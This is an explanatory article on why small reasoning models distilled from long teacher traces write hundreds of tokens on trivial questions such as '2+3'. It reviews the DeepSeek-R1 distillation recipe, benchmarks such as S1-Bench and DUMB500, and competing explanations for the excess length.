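# Overthinking on trivial queries by models distilled from long reasoning traces

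## What a distilled reasoning model is and what counts as overthinking

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. A distilled reasoning model is a smaller model that learned to do this by training on text written by a larger one. The larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. Distillation takes far less computation than teaching a small model to reason by trial and error, and it works well on hard problems. But many students write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they reply to a greeting or add two digits (a token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one). Researchers call this habit overthinking and disagree about its cause.

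### How a reasoning model writes and stops

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, and that token is added to the text from which the model computes the next step. Reasoning models work the same way, but their output has two parts. *Don't Overthink It*, a survey of the field (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), defines these as a sequence of reasoning steps followed by a final answer. The reasoning steps make up the reasoning trace, which starts with a special marker and ends with another, the end-of-thinking token. The final answer is usually short.

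The reasoning trace ends the first time the software samples the end-of-thinking token, an ordinary entry in the model's vocabulary, with no outside check on whether the reasoning is complete. If the token is never sampled, the model keeps writing until it hits the length limit, a failure known as endless thinking. Some models can also skip the trace. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) describes how, in the Qwen3 family, the software can insert an empty reasoning block in advance so that the model answers directly.

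### The recipe

The best-known example of distillation is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek published a large reasoning model and six smaller student models. Later projects have changed the details but kept the main steps much the same.

DeepSeek first trained a teacher model, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. On mathematics, code and logic, the program gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for placing the reasoning between the required tags. Neither reward depended on length. In an early version of the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, responses grew steadily longer during training, and reflective markers (words such as "wait" and "check" that signal hesitation or checking) became five to seven times as frequent.

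Next, the developers used the teacher to write training examples. They sampled several responses to each of a large set of problems and kept only the correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. When a simple rule could not determine whether a response was correct, another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared it with a reference answer. The developers also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because these were hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. The developers added about 200,000 others, covering writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. Simple greetings in this second group had no reasoning trace. The mathematical examples averaged 6,094 tokens and the programming examples 7,436.

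The reasoning examples came from a checkpoint partway through DeepSeek-R1's training. The released model went through further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so comparisons between a student and the public DeepSeek-R1 use a model that is similar but not identical to the one that wrote the traces.

The last step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the examples token by token. DeepSeek applied it to four models from the Qwen family, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two from the Llama family, with 8 and 70 billion. Each went through the data two or three times. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, write the quantity that this kind of training minimises as

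$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_S) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_t \log p_{\theta_S}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is the teacher's response, $D$ is the filtered set of examples, and $\theta_S$ denotes the student's weights. The loss falls as the student assigns more probability to the teacher's next token, given the problem and the teacher's preceding tokens. During training, the student therefore always continues the teacher's text rather than its own. Each example contributes one term to the sum for the end-of-thinking token. In a 6,000-token example, nearly all the other terms are for tokens that continue the reasoning.

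DeepSeek's researchers did not follow this with reinforcement learning, although they expected it to help, because they wanted to show what distillation could do by itself. Even without it, the 1.5-billion-parameter student solved 28.9% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, on a single attempt, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, a much larger model without long reasoning. But no stage of training scored the students on the length of their own replies.

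### What a test for correct answers leaves alone

Rejection sampling sounds like quality control, and for answers it is. It does much less for length. If the teacher produces response $y$ to problem $x$ with probability $p_T(y \mid x)$, the responses that survive follow the distribution

$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_T(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the final answer in } y \text{ is correct}]$$

The filter removes wrong responses and leaves the proportions among the correct ones unchanged. It can lower the average response length in the training data only where the teacher's long attempts fail more often than its short ones, which may happen on hard problems. On easy problems the teacher is nearly always right, so the filter removes almost nothing.

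Suppose a teacher model always adds 2 and 3 correctly, but uses 900 tokens in nine of every ten responses and 40 in the other. A correctness filter keeps every response, so nine in ten of the student's training examples are long. Because the loss is summed over tokens, those long examples account for 8,100 of every 8,140 tokens the student trains on.

Kim and colleagues built a training set that shows this. They blended a reasoning model with a model that answers briefly, in varying proportions, and used the blends as teachers. They kept only the problems that every blend had solved, between 1,015 and 2,261 out of 4,000 depending on the pair of models. The brief model had also solved all of these problems, so every long trace in the set was longer than its problem required, though every one had passed the test for correctness. The students' outputs followed their teacher's in style and length.

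The choice of teacher can affect length more than the filter does. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), two large teachers each produced more than 280,000 verified-correct traces at similar accuracy, but gpt-oss-120B's traces were roughly half as long as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's. On a set of easy arithmetic problems, gpt-oss-120B averaged 716 characters and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B averaged 1,750. Other properties of a trace also pass the filter unchecked. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) varied only whether the model writing the traces had seen the answer beforehand, and showing it the answer lowered the distilled model's score on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics, by 16.2 points. A developer can add a second test that favours short responses, but the DeepSeek recipe did not include one.

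### Thirteen solutions to "2+3"

Chen, Xu and colleagues published the first systematic report of overthinking, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, in December 2024, before DeepSeek released its distilled models. They asked several models to add 2 and 3. QwQ-32B-Preview, an experimental reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote 901 tokens containing 13 separate solutions. The first took 39 tokens and was right. In the later ones, the model broke the addition into smaller steps, counted objects, checked the result by subtraction, set up simple equations, converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals, and considered whether modular arithmetic might change the result. Several solutions repeated an earlier approach. On average, the reasoning models in the test used about twenty times as many tokens on the question as conventional ones.

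Chen and colleagues count any stretch of the response that contains an explicit answer as a solution, often called a solution round. They measure waste using outcome efficiency, the share of a response's tokens used by the time it first states the correct answer, averaged over all questions. A response with no correct answer scores zero. The response to "2+3" reaches the correct answer after 39 of 901 tokens, so it scores 4.3%. A second, more generous measure counts the tokens of every solution that brings a new approach, and on this measure the same response scores 35.8%.

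The same pattern appeared in school and competition mathematics, where the first answer was already correct more than 85% of the time, according to the slides Chen and colleagues prepared for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. In a version of the paper, the figure is above 92%, counting only responses that reach the correct answer at some point. Chen and colleagues also drew ten responses to each of a set of training problems from QwQ-32B-Preview and discarded the wrong ones. The shortest remaining response to each problem averaged 1,051 tokens and the longest 2,259, so a model's correct responses to the same problems can differ about twofold in length.

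These results are now dated, and neither of the reasoning models that Chen and colleagues mainly studied was a small student. One was Qwen's QwQ-32B-Preview, which has 32.5 billion parameters. Its developers warn in the model card that it can reason in circles and produce long responses with no conclusion. They don't explain how they trained it, so it may have learned partly from other models' traces. The other was DeepSeek-R1, which came to check its work more during reinforcement learning, so overthinking existed before anyone distilled that model into smaller ones. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that DeepSeek-R1 overthinks, although they also reported that it tends to spend fewer than 100 tokens on "1+1". Small models still overthink. In one case from *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,680 tokens, faltered while repeatedly checking its work and got the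 answer wrong.

### An annotated example

The following trace is invented. It is much shorter than the real one for "2+3", but it has the same parts.

| Invented text | What it is |
|---|---|
| "I need to add 2 and 3. Counting up three from 2 gives 5." | The first solution round. **The first answer** is here, and it is correct. |
| "Wait, let me recheck. 5 minus 3 is 2, so 5 is right." | **A later check.** "Wait" and "recheck" are reflective markers, and the subtraction is self-verification: the model tests a result it already has. |
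| "Alternatively, two apples and three apples make five apples." | **Another later check**, by a different method and with the same result. |
| "Hmm, could the question mean another number base? In base ten it is 5." | **A third check**, prompted by a doubt that nothing in the question raises. |
| (the end-of-thinking token) | **The stop.** The trace closes here. |
| "2 + 3 = 5" | The final answer. |

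A model without long reasoning would have written only the last line, or something close to it. If the model repeated the subtraction twenty times in the same words, it would be looping, which means repeating the same text or steps without progress. If it never produced the end-of-thinking token, the result would be endless thinking, and the model would never use the correct answer from its first line.

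### Where checking becomes overthinking

Overthinking means writing more reasoning than a correct answer needs, with little or no gain in accuracy. Published definitions differ mostly in wording. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) emphasizes thinking tokens that bring marginal or no gains, while Yue and colleagues distinguish full-length traces on simple questions from needless, repeated self-doubt.

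It is hard to decide how much reasoning an answer needs. Outcome efficiency counts everything after the first correct answer as waste, which is rather strict, because a model has no answer key and a second look at a difficult problem may well catch a mistake. Chen and colleagues seem to have accepted this in practice. When they trained QwQ-32B-Preview to be briefer, their preferred examples kept the first correct solution and one further round of checking.

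Trivial queries remove most of this difficulty. A trivial query is a question or message that small models without long reasoning handle reliably in a few dozen tokens. The benchmark in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly uses questions that conventional models solve easily. If a small model gets the answer right almost every time without long reasoning, a long trace can improve very little, so nearly all of the extra text is excess.

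### The dispute

The simplest explanation for why distilled students write so much on trivial questions is that they copy the length of their teacher's traces. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes students as "partially inheriting the teacher's inefficiencies", and *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that adding more long traces to a chat model's training data led to excessive reflection and backtracking. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) instead attribute looping to imperfect learning. They argue that a student that had learned its teacher perfectly should not loop much more than the teacher does, yet on competition problems one student looped in 30% of its responses and its teacher in 4%, when the software always chose the most likely token. Those problems were hard, so it is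 unclear how far the argument applies to "2+3". *Solving Without Stopping* attributes the excess to poor judgment about when to stop. It argues that solving a problem and recognising that it is solved are separate abilities, and that small students gain only the first from distillation. These explanations can overlap, and *CoTJudger* (2026) in effect combines two of them in concluding that distillation often passes on the teacher's wordiness without its ability to verify. But they also make different predictions that experiments can test. If students copy length, they should write about as much as their teachers, and less when the training traces are shorter. If imperfect learning is the cause, students should write more than their teachers, and the gap should be larger for smaller students. If students lack a sense of when to stop, the correct answer should often appear early in the trace,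 with the student writing on past it.

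## How many tokens these models spend as questions get easier

All three predictions are about length, and testing them requires questions that are easy for a small model. The usual benchmarks contain few such questions. According to *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, four conventional models with 7 to 9 billion parameters average 58% on MATH-500 and 87% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A long trace on those benchmarks is therefore not clearly wasteful.

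### Questions that small models never miss

The same paper introduces S1-Bench, a set of 422 very short questions, 220 in English and 202 in Chinese. They cover 28 task types in four categories: reasoning, knowledge, following instructions, and analysing sentences. Typical questions ask how many minutes equal 120 seconds, what the chemical symbol for oxygen is, and whether "hello" is English or Japanese.

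The developers used reviewers and then four test models to check that the questions were simple. Two large models drafted 100 questions with answers for each type. Three graduate students and two other models assessed whether each question was clear, had an easily checked answer and needed almost no reasoning, and the students kept, rewrote or dropped it. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Gemma-2-9B then each answered every remaining question 30 times, ten at each of three temperatures (a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is). GPT-4o marked the answers. A question entered the benchmark only if every model was right all 30 times. Otherwise a model simplified it, and the developers dropped it if it still failed after three rounds. The four models averaged 42 tokens per response on the final set.

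This is a strict standard. On the easy questions in *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), a similar benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B scores 85% and Qwen2.5-7B scores 94% without a reasoning trace. But the models used to certify S1-Bench are several times larger than the smallest distilled models. The closest check for models that small is Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 98% at temperature 0 with its reasoning switched off.

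The developers then gave S1-Bench to 28 reasoning models, sampling five responses per question with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The models averaged 578 tokens per response, 13.8 times as many as the four conventional models. Individual models' averages ranged from 130 tokens for OpenAI's o4-mini to 1,095 for Light-R1-32B. Response lengths were more similar within model families than among models of similar size.

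The 28 models behind the 13.8 figure include commercial systems and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, so it is not an estimate for small distilled students. DeepSeek's six students averaged between 430 and 490 tokens, 10 to 12 times the figure for conventional models. The multiple also depends on the baseline. Qwen3-1.7B writes 596 tokens with its reasoning on and 114 with it off, a ratio of about five.

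Long reasoning can't improve on the conventional models' accuracy on S1-Bench, but it could reduce accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of DeepSeek's students, was right in 81.5% of its responses and got all five responses right on only 54.5% of the questions. Long traces may not be the cause of these errors, though. DeepSeek built this student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, and the student did worse on the knowledge questions (75%) than on the reasoning ones (86%). Some of the errors probably come from gaps in the original model's knowledge.

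### From contest problems down to one-line questions

The paper also reports how much two of the students wrote on harder material.

| Test | 1.5B student: tokens | 1.5B student: correct | 7B student: tokens | 7B student: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1-Bench | 489 | 81.5% | 454 | 95.2% |
| MATH-500 | 5,534 | 82.1% | 3,593 | 92.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,339 | 28.1% | 10,490 | 52.9% |

The students write less when questions are easier. The 1.5B model's average falls about 25-fold from AIME to S1-Bench, and the real drop is probably larger, because a 16,384-token limit lowered the AIME average. This rules out any explanation in which a student writes a fixed amount regardless of the question.

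But at 489 tokens, the 1.5B student still writes almost twelve times as much as the conventional models need. Its length also varies little within S1-Bench. Across the benchmark's four categories and two languages, the conventional models' averages range from 8 to 75 tokens, a ninefold difference that reflects how much there is to say, while the student's range only from 330 to 585. The student seems to write at least several hundred tokens even when the answer is a single word. The multiples are therefore largest for instruction-following questions, since the conventional models need only about 8 tokens for the English ones.

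The student's internal activations contain information related to a question's difficulty before it writes anything. S1-Bench tested for this with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. It trained the probe on activations at the last token of each question to separate S1-Bench questions from 2025 AIME problems, then applied it to MATH-500, whose problems come in five levels of difficulty. For the 1.5B student, the probe labelled 46.5% of level 1 problems and 92.5% of level 5 problems as hard. The information may be fairly superficial, since AIME problems are also longer than S1-Bench questions and use different vocabulary, and a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds.

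A model's remarks about difficulty are also a poor guide to the length of its responses. Many responses open by remarking that the question looks simple, but for 18 of the 23 models the developers compared, these responses were longer than the model's average.

### Thousands of tokens on basic arithmetic

Other measurements are much higher. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 kinds of calculation, including adding, sorting, dividing, averaging and counting the even numbers in a list. It used newly generated problems, so no model could have memorised the answers, and let each model write up to its maximum length. Its clearest comparisons are within Microsoft's Phi-4 family, which has both conventional models and versions trained to produce long reasoning.

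| Model | Parameters | Average tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 379 | 78.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 6,066 | 72.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 6,781 | 69.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 292 | 54.6% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 3.8 billion | 3,172 | 70.2% |

Phi-4-reasoning wrote 16 times as much as Phi-4 and was right less often, which is clear overthinking. Phi-4-mini-reasoning wrote about 11 times as much as Phi-4-mini, but its accuracy was almost 16 percentage points higher, so some of the extra text was useful.

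The paper's introduction reports about 6,780 tokens for reasoning models and 378 for standard ones, and its abstract gives the ratio as about 18. These figures match a single pair of models, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Phi-4, though they read like averages over many. The six Qwen3 models in the study, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, averaged between 2,846 and 3,608 tokens.

Some of these calculations are also not trivial. Most of the tasks use a list of 8, 16, 32 or 64 whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, and 64 such numbers would be hard to add without paper. Phi-4 gets about a fifth of the problems wrong. The difference in tokens between the two models varies widely by problem. To divide 984 by 24, Phi-4 used 47 tokens and Phi-4-reasoning used 1,456, because it verified the same correct answer three times. To add eight numbers, Phi-4 used 272 tokens and Phi-4-reasoning used 4,837. To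 sort a short list, Phi-4 used 89 tokens and Phi-4-reasoning used only 312. It used the extra tokens to separate the negative numbers from the positive ones, which is a sensible way to avoid mistakes.

Srivastava and colleagues also read and labelled about 5,000 responses from 12 reasoning models and 12 standard ones. Most of the long traces wasted tokens by repeatedly verifying a result, contradicting an earlier step, wandering into irrelevant matters, or failing to stop. Less than 2% of traces failed to stop. In about 11%, the extra text broke the problem into steps that could be checked. Asking Phi-4-reasoning to be concise reduced its output by 63% and lowered its accuracy, but it still wrote 5.9 times as much as Phi-4.

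### Why some studies find hundreds of tokens and others thousands

Much of the gap in token counts comes from the tasks. Conventional models, which write little that isn't needed, use seven to nine times as many tokens on the arithmetic problems as on S1-Bench. Qwen2.5-7B averages 287 tokens on arithmetic and 43 on S1-Bench, and Llama-3.1-8B averages 366 and 42. Relative to conventional models, the excess is similar in the two studies. DeepSeek's students write 10 to 12 times as much on S1-Bench, while Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning write 11 and 16 times as much on arithmetic. This ratio is a better basis for comparing studies than the raw count.

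Questions labeled as trivial can still be hard for models. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls its easiest puzzles "Trivial", but several large models wrote 4,000 to 11,000 tokens on them, and the best model, GPT-5, solved only 84%. Probably none of these puzzles would qualify for S1-Bench.

The choice of model matters too, even on identical questions: Light-R1-32B writes more than eight times as much as o4-mini on S1-Bench.

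S1-Bench excludes responses that never finish from its token averages. For the 1.5B student, this removes 2.4% of responses, or 8.1% when the software always chooses the most likely token. If each unfinished response counted as 10,000 tokens, the benchmark's limit, the student's average would rise from 489 to about 720, and a third of its tokens would come from responses that never reached an answer. With the most likely token always chosen, the average would rise from 474 to about 1,240.

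Other studies of the same DeepSeek students handle unfinished responses differently. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) observes only the first 8,192 tokens and includes unfinished traces in the average at that length. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cuts responses off at 75,000 tokens. If 2.4% of the 1.5B student's responses to S1-Bench never ended, its average would be about 680 tokens under the 8,192-token rule. The same typical behaviour would give an average of about 2,290 tokens under a 75,000-token limit with unfinished responses counted in full.

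The figure of 489 therefore describes a response that ends normally. It is suitable for measuring the everyday habit of checking "2+3" several times, but not for estimating the cost of running the model, and it leaves out most of the evidence about looping.

### DUMB500 and two measures of waste

Another way to estimate waste, besides comparing a student with a conventional model, is to measure how short a correct response to the same question can be. *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (Pu, Saxon and colleagues, 2025) does this and also provides DUMB500, a set of 500 easy questions in four groups: mathematics, casual conversation, basic programming, and small writing tasks such as paraphrasing or translation. Pu, Saxon and colleagues wrote the questions by hand, aiming for ones that any person could answer without effort. Unlike the S1-Bench developers, they did not require small models to answer each one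 correctly.

They define a question's difficulty as the rate at which models get it wrong. For a model $M$ that answers question $q$ a total of $n$ times,

$$D_M(q) = \frac{\text{number of wrong responses}}{n}$$

and the difficulty of the question, $\bar{D}(q)$, is the average of $D_M(q)$ over all the models tested. If one model is wrong in one response out of four and another is never wrong, the question's difficulty is 0.125.

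This works well for hard questions but less well for easy ones. Every question that all models always get right has a difficulty of zero, whether the answer takes five words or a page. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) avoids this problem by defining difficulty as the length of the shortest opening portion of a model's reasoning that is enough for the model to give the correct answer. A question that the model can answer correctly without reasoning has a difficulty of zero. However, under this definition, the same question can have a different difficulty for every model.

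Pu and colleagues then define two overthinking scores, both in tokens. The global score compares a model's usual length with the shortest correct response that any model produced:

$$O_g(M) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(\text{average length of } M\text{'s responses to } q - \text{shortest correct response to } q \text{ by any model}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions. The local score compares a model only with itself:

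$$O_{\text{env}}(M) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(\text{longest response by } M \text{ to } q - \text{shortest response by } M \text{ to } q\right)$$

The table below works through both scores for a student that answers two questions four times each. All the numbers are invented.

| | Easy question | Hard question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's response lengths | 200, 300, 500, 1,000 | 3,000, 4,000, 6,000, 7,000 | |
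| Student's average length | 500 | 5,000 | |
| Shortest correct response by any model | 20 | 1,000 | |
| Global score | 480 | 4,000 | 2,240 |
| Local score | 800 | 4,000 | 2,400 |

The student writes 25 times as many tokens as it needs on the easy question and five times as many on the hard one. But the hard question accounts for about 90% of the global score, because both scores add up tokens rather than ratios. A high score can therefore come almost entirely from hard questions.

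The local score measures how inconsistent a model is, so a student that wrote exactly 900 tokens every time it added 2 and 3 would score zero on that question. The global score doesn't have this fault, but it depends on which other models are in the comparison, and a single lucky guess can set a very low minimum.

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Pu and colleagues report a local score of 5,730 and a global score of 4,262, compared with 291 and 219 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a conventional model. Although these scores appear in the paper that introduced DUMB500, they don't measure how many tokens the distilled model wastes on easy questions. They come from MATH-500, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). Pu and colleagues say they wrote DUMB500 because these sets contain very few easy questions. The scores are also too high to be tokens wasted on easy questions,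 since the same model's finished responses on S1-Bench average 489 tokens in total.

The main finding on DUMB500 is that models that wrote more did not score higher in mathematics and tended to score lower in conversation, programming and writing tasks. The mathematics result is convincing because the questions have definite answers. The conversation and writing results are weaker evidence that length does harm, because GPT-4o marked those responses partly on whether they were concise, so a long response loses marks for its length alone. A program marks the programming questions by running test cases, so they don't have this problem.

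### When harder versions do not get longer traces

S1-Bench, MATH-500 and AIME differ in subject and style as well as difficulty. A cleaner test keeps the question the same and changes only the amount of work. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) uses 40 question templates for this, ten each in mathematics, science, language and code. Every template has 30 variants, and variant $N$ requires the same operation $N$ times. In one template, the model repeatedly updates a small matrix by a fixed rule. In others, it moves through a maze of letters or works out what a short program prints after $N$ passes through a loop.

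They ran ten reasoning models, with eight responses to each variant and a limit of 20,480 tokens. They rescaled the reasoning lengths so that no single template could dominate, then averaged them over the templates for each variant number. Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between variant number and length, which is 1 if every step up in difficulty brings a longer trace, 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if the order is exactly reversed.

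| Model | Mathematics | Science | Language | Code | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.861 | 0.910 | −0.346 | 0.151 | 0.875 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.956 | 0.975 | 0.901 | 0.970 | 0.991 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.864 | 0.963 | 0.988 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.978 | 0.973 | 0.903 | 0.980 | 0.990 |

The smallest student is the exception. The other nine models have overall correlations between 0.967 and 0.995. They include Thinkless-1.5B, which is the same size as the smallest student but had extra training to control the length of its reasoning, so a model of 1.5 billion parameters can have a correlation in this range.

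Nearly every model wrote more on harder variants, so The Decoder's headline for its report on the study, *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, goes well beyond these results. The headline does fit a separate example, in which DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to answer a question that required both a sum and a square.

Even for the 1.5B student, the negative correlation in language deserves little weight. It is −0.346 across 30 points, which by the usual test is just short of being distinguishable from zero. The safer reading is that the length of the student's responses to language and code questions had little to do with how much work the questions required.

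One possible reason is that these questions were too hard for the student. Its accuracy fell steadily as the mathematics variants got harder (a correlation of −0.795), but in language it was only weakly related to difficulty (−0.210), as one would expect if the student often failed even the easiest variants. Much larger models can also write less on problems they cannot solve. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's failed attempts averaged 79,100 tokens on the most solvable problems and 54,800 on the least solvable, and suggests that models abandon lines of reasoning sooner when a problem is very hard. If the 1.5B student does something similar, the flat slope reflects its behavior on hard questions more than on easy ones.

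Some measurements are also odd. On certain code questions, the student model closed its reasoning immediately, which counts as a length of zero, and then worked through the problem in the section meant for its final answer.

Zhang and colleagues also joined pairs of unrelated MATH-500 problems into single questions, which should take about as much reasoning as the two problems separately. All ten models departed from this, and the 1.5B student, which can write hundreds of tokens too many on a one-line question, departed furthest. For one pair, it solved each problem on every attempt when given them separately, averaging 2,177 tokens on one and 3,547 on the other. When given both together, it wrote 732 tokens, about 5,000 fewer than those averages combined, and was right in a quarter of its attempts.

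Further training largely removed the problem. Zhang and colleagues had the 14B student write several solutions to single and joined problems, then kept the correct ones for which the length of the joined solution was closest to the sum of the single solutions' lengths. Training the 1.5B student on 3,900 of these examples raised its overall correlation from 0.875 to 0.977 and its correlation on code from 0.151 to 0.914. These gains are measured against the student before the extra training, so they may come from the selection by length or simply from more practice on a better model's solutions.

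## The case that the length comes from the teacher's traces

Zhang and colleagues changed how one student's response length varied with difficulty by changing the solutions it trained on, as we would expect if students learn length from their training text. The stronger version of this explanation holds that students learn what tends to come next in a teacher's trace, and that a check tends to come after an answer. The drop in length from contest problems to easy questions rules out a cruder version, in which a student memorises a typical number of tokens.

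### How a student could learn needless checks

Supervised fine-tuning gives every token in the teacher's trace the same weight, whether or not the token is useful. If the teacher wrote "Wait" after a correct answer, the student lowers its loss by predicting "Wait" there, just as it does by predicting a step of the calculation.

*DeepSeek-R1* includes samples of this training text. In one, the task is to write a small Python class that stores words with their definitions and looks them up. After writing the complete code, the teacher checks whether the output needs quotation marks, works through the example in the question, considers what happens if a word is empty, and confirms that the lookup searches the right part of the data. None of this changes the code, but a student trained on the example is trained to reproduce all four checks. In another sample, the task is to write a short poem,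 and the trace plans the theme, rhyme scheme and stanzas, so students are also trained on long reasoning for tasks with no answer to verify.

A small calculation shows how this could lengthen replies to trivial queries. Suppose that each time the teacher finishes a solution round, it closes its reasoning with probability $s$ and otherwise starts another round. Then

$$\text{average number of rounds} = \frac{1}{s}$$

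If $s$ is 0.25, the teacher averages four rounds. A student that learns the same probability will also average four, without learning anything about length directly. If most of the training problems are hard, $s$ mostly reflects how often the teacher stops on hard problems, and a student that applies it to "2+3" will solve the sum four times on average. In real models, $s$ varies with the question and the text so far, but the explanation only requires it to stay well below 1 on easy questions.

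*Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* offers some support for thinking in rounds. On S1-Bench, it found that the first round was about equally long across reasoning models, and that the wordier models wrote more mainly because they added more rounds after it.

An experiment with shortened training text shows why the crude version fails. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a conventional model, on 1,000 reasoning traces. In one run they limited each example to 4,096 tokens, which cut off the end of 74% of them, and in another they kept every example whole. The student trained on the shortened examples wrote more, averaging 5,324 thinking tokens on MATH-500, compared with 3,268 for the other student, and 20,721 on AIME 2024, compared with 6,984. Accuracy on MATH-500 was nearly the same (90% and 91%). Muennighoff and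 colleagues attribute the extra length to the cuts removing much of the student's practice at moving from reasoning to an answer, which corresponds to a lower $s$ in the calculation above.

### Similar lengths within a family

If training text determines length, students trained on the same text should write similar amounts, whatever their size. On S1-Bench, the average lengths of the six DeepSeek students differ by only 14%, although the largest has almost 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. The Qwen3 models, which have 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, average 583 to 702 tokens, and the two Nemotron models, with 8 and 49 billion, average 373 and 363. The Light-R1 family is an exception, with averages from 496 to 1,095.

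The most useful comparison is with the s1.1 models. A week after releasing their first model, which was trained on traces from Google's Gemini, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced those traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1 for the same 1,000 questions. The s1.1 students and DeepSeek's own students therefore have nearly the same teacher but trained on different selections of its traces. The s1.1 students write 1.6 times as much as DeepSeek's at 7 billion parameters, 1.8 times as much at 14 billion and 2.3 times at 32 billion.

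These averages leave out unfinished responses. The last column below extends the earlier estimate for the 1.5B student to both families by counting every response that failed the benchmark's format check as 10,000 tokens. This is an upper estimate, because some of those responses may have failed for other reasons.

| Student | Average tokens, finished responses | Average if failed responses ran to the limit |
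|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5B | 490 | 720 |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 455 | 527 |
| DeepSeek, 8B | 452 | 497 |
| DeepSeek, 14B | 475 | 475 |
| DeepSeek, 32B | 430 | 430 |
| DeepSeek, 70B | 454 | 462 |
| s1.1, 7B | 711 | 1,737 |
| s1.1, 14B | 840 | 1,079 |
| s1.1, 32B | 998 | 1,040 |

Among finished responses, smaller students don't write more, and in the s1.1 family the largest student writes the most. This fits copying better than imperfect learning. But in the last column, the smallest student in each family has the highest average, as imperfect learning predicts. The clustering by family is therefore good evidence that the length of ordinary replies comes from the teacher's traces, but weak evidence for the replies that go wrong.

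The difference between the two families has several possible causes, because their training differed in much more than the choice of traces.

| | DeepSeek's students | s1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of traces | A checkpoint from partway through DeepSeek-R1's training | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Examples | About 800,000 | 1,000 |
| Passes through the data | 2 to 3 | 5 |
| Content | Mathematics, code and logic, plus about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and similar tasks | Hard problems, mostly in mathematics and science |
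| Correctness of reasoning traces | Filtered for correct answers | 63% correct |
| Starting model at 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |

Muennighoff and colleagues chose their questions in a way that fits the copying explanation well. They discarded questions that either of two conventional Qwen models could solve. To fill most of the remaining places, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question within it, favoring questions with longer traces. Each question was half as likely to be picked as the one with the next longest trace, so the question with the longest trace had roughly an even chance each time its subject came up. The ranking used the original Gemini traces, but questions that draw long traces from one model probably draw them from another. The students trained on this selection wrote more on easy questions too.

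Training set size is another possible explanation. An s1.1 student sees 5,000 examples in total over five passes, while a DeepSeek student sees between 1.6 and 2.4 million. DeepSeek's students therefore saw several hundred times as many trace endings, and the s1.1 students may write more only because they didn't learn to end a trace as well.

The gap between the families also varies by type of question. On English instruction-following questions, such as a request for a word with a certain number of letters, the 7B s1.1 student averages 1,923 tokens and DeepSeek's averages 354. On English questions that ask for an analysis of a sentence, they average 529 and 510. A generally wordier style should make both kinds of answer longer. It seems more likely that DeepSeek's 200,000 additional examples, which include simple requests with short replies, taught its students how to handle instructions.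 If so, the training data still explains the difference, but the mix of tasks matters more than the length of the reasoning traces.

### Fifty answers to unanswerable questions

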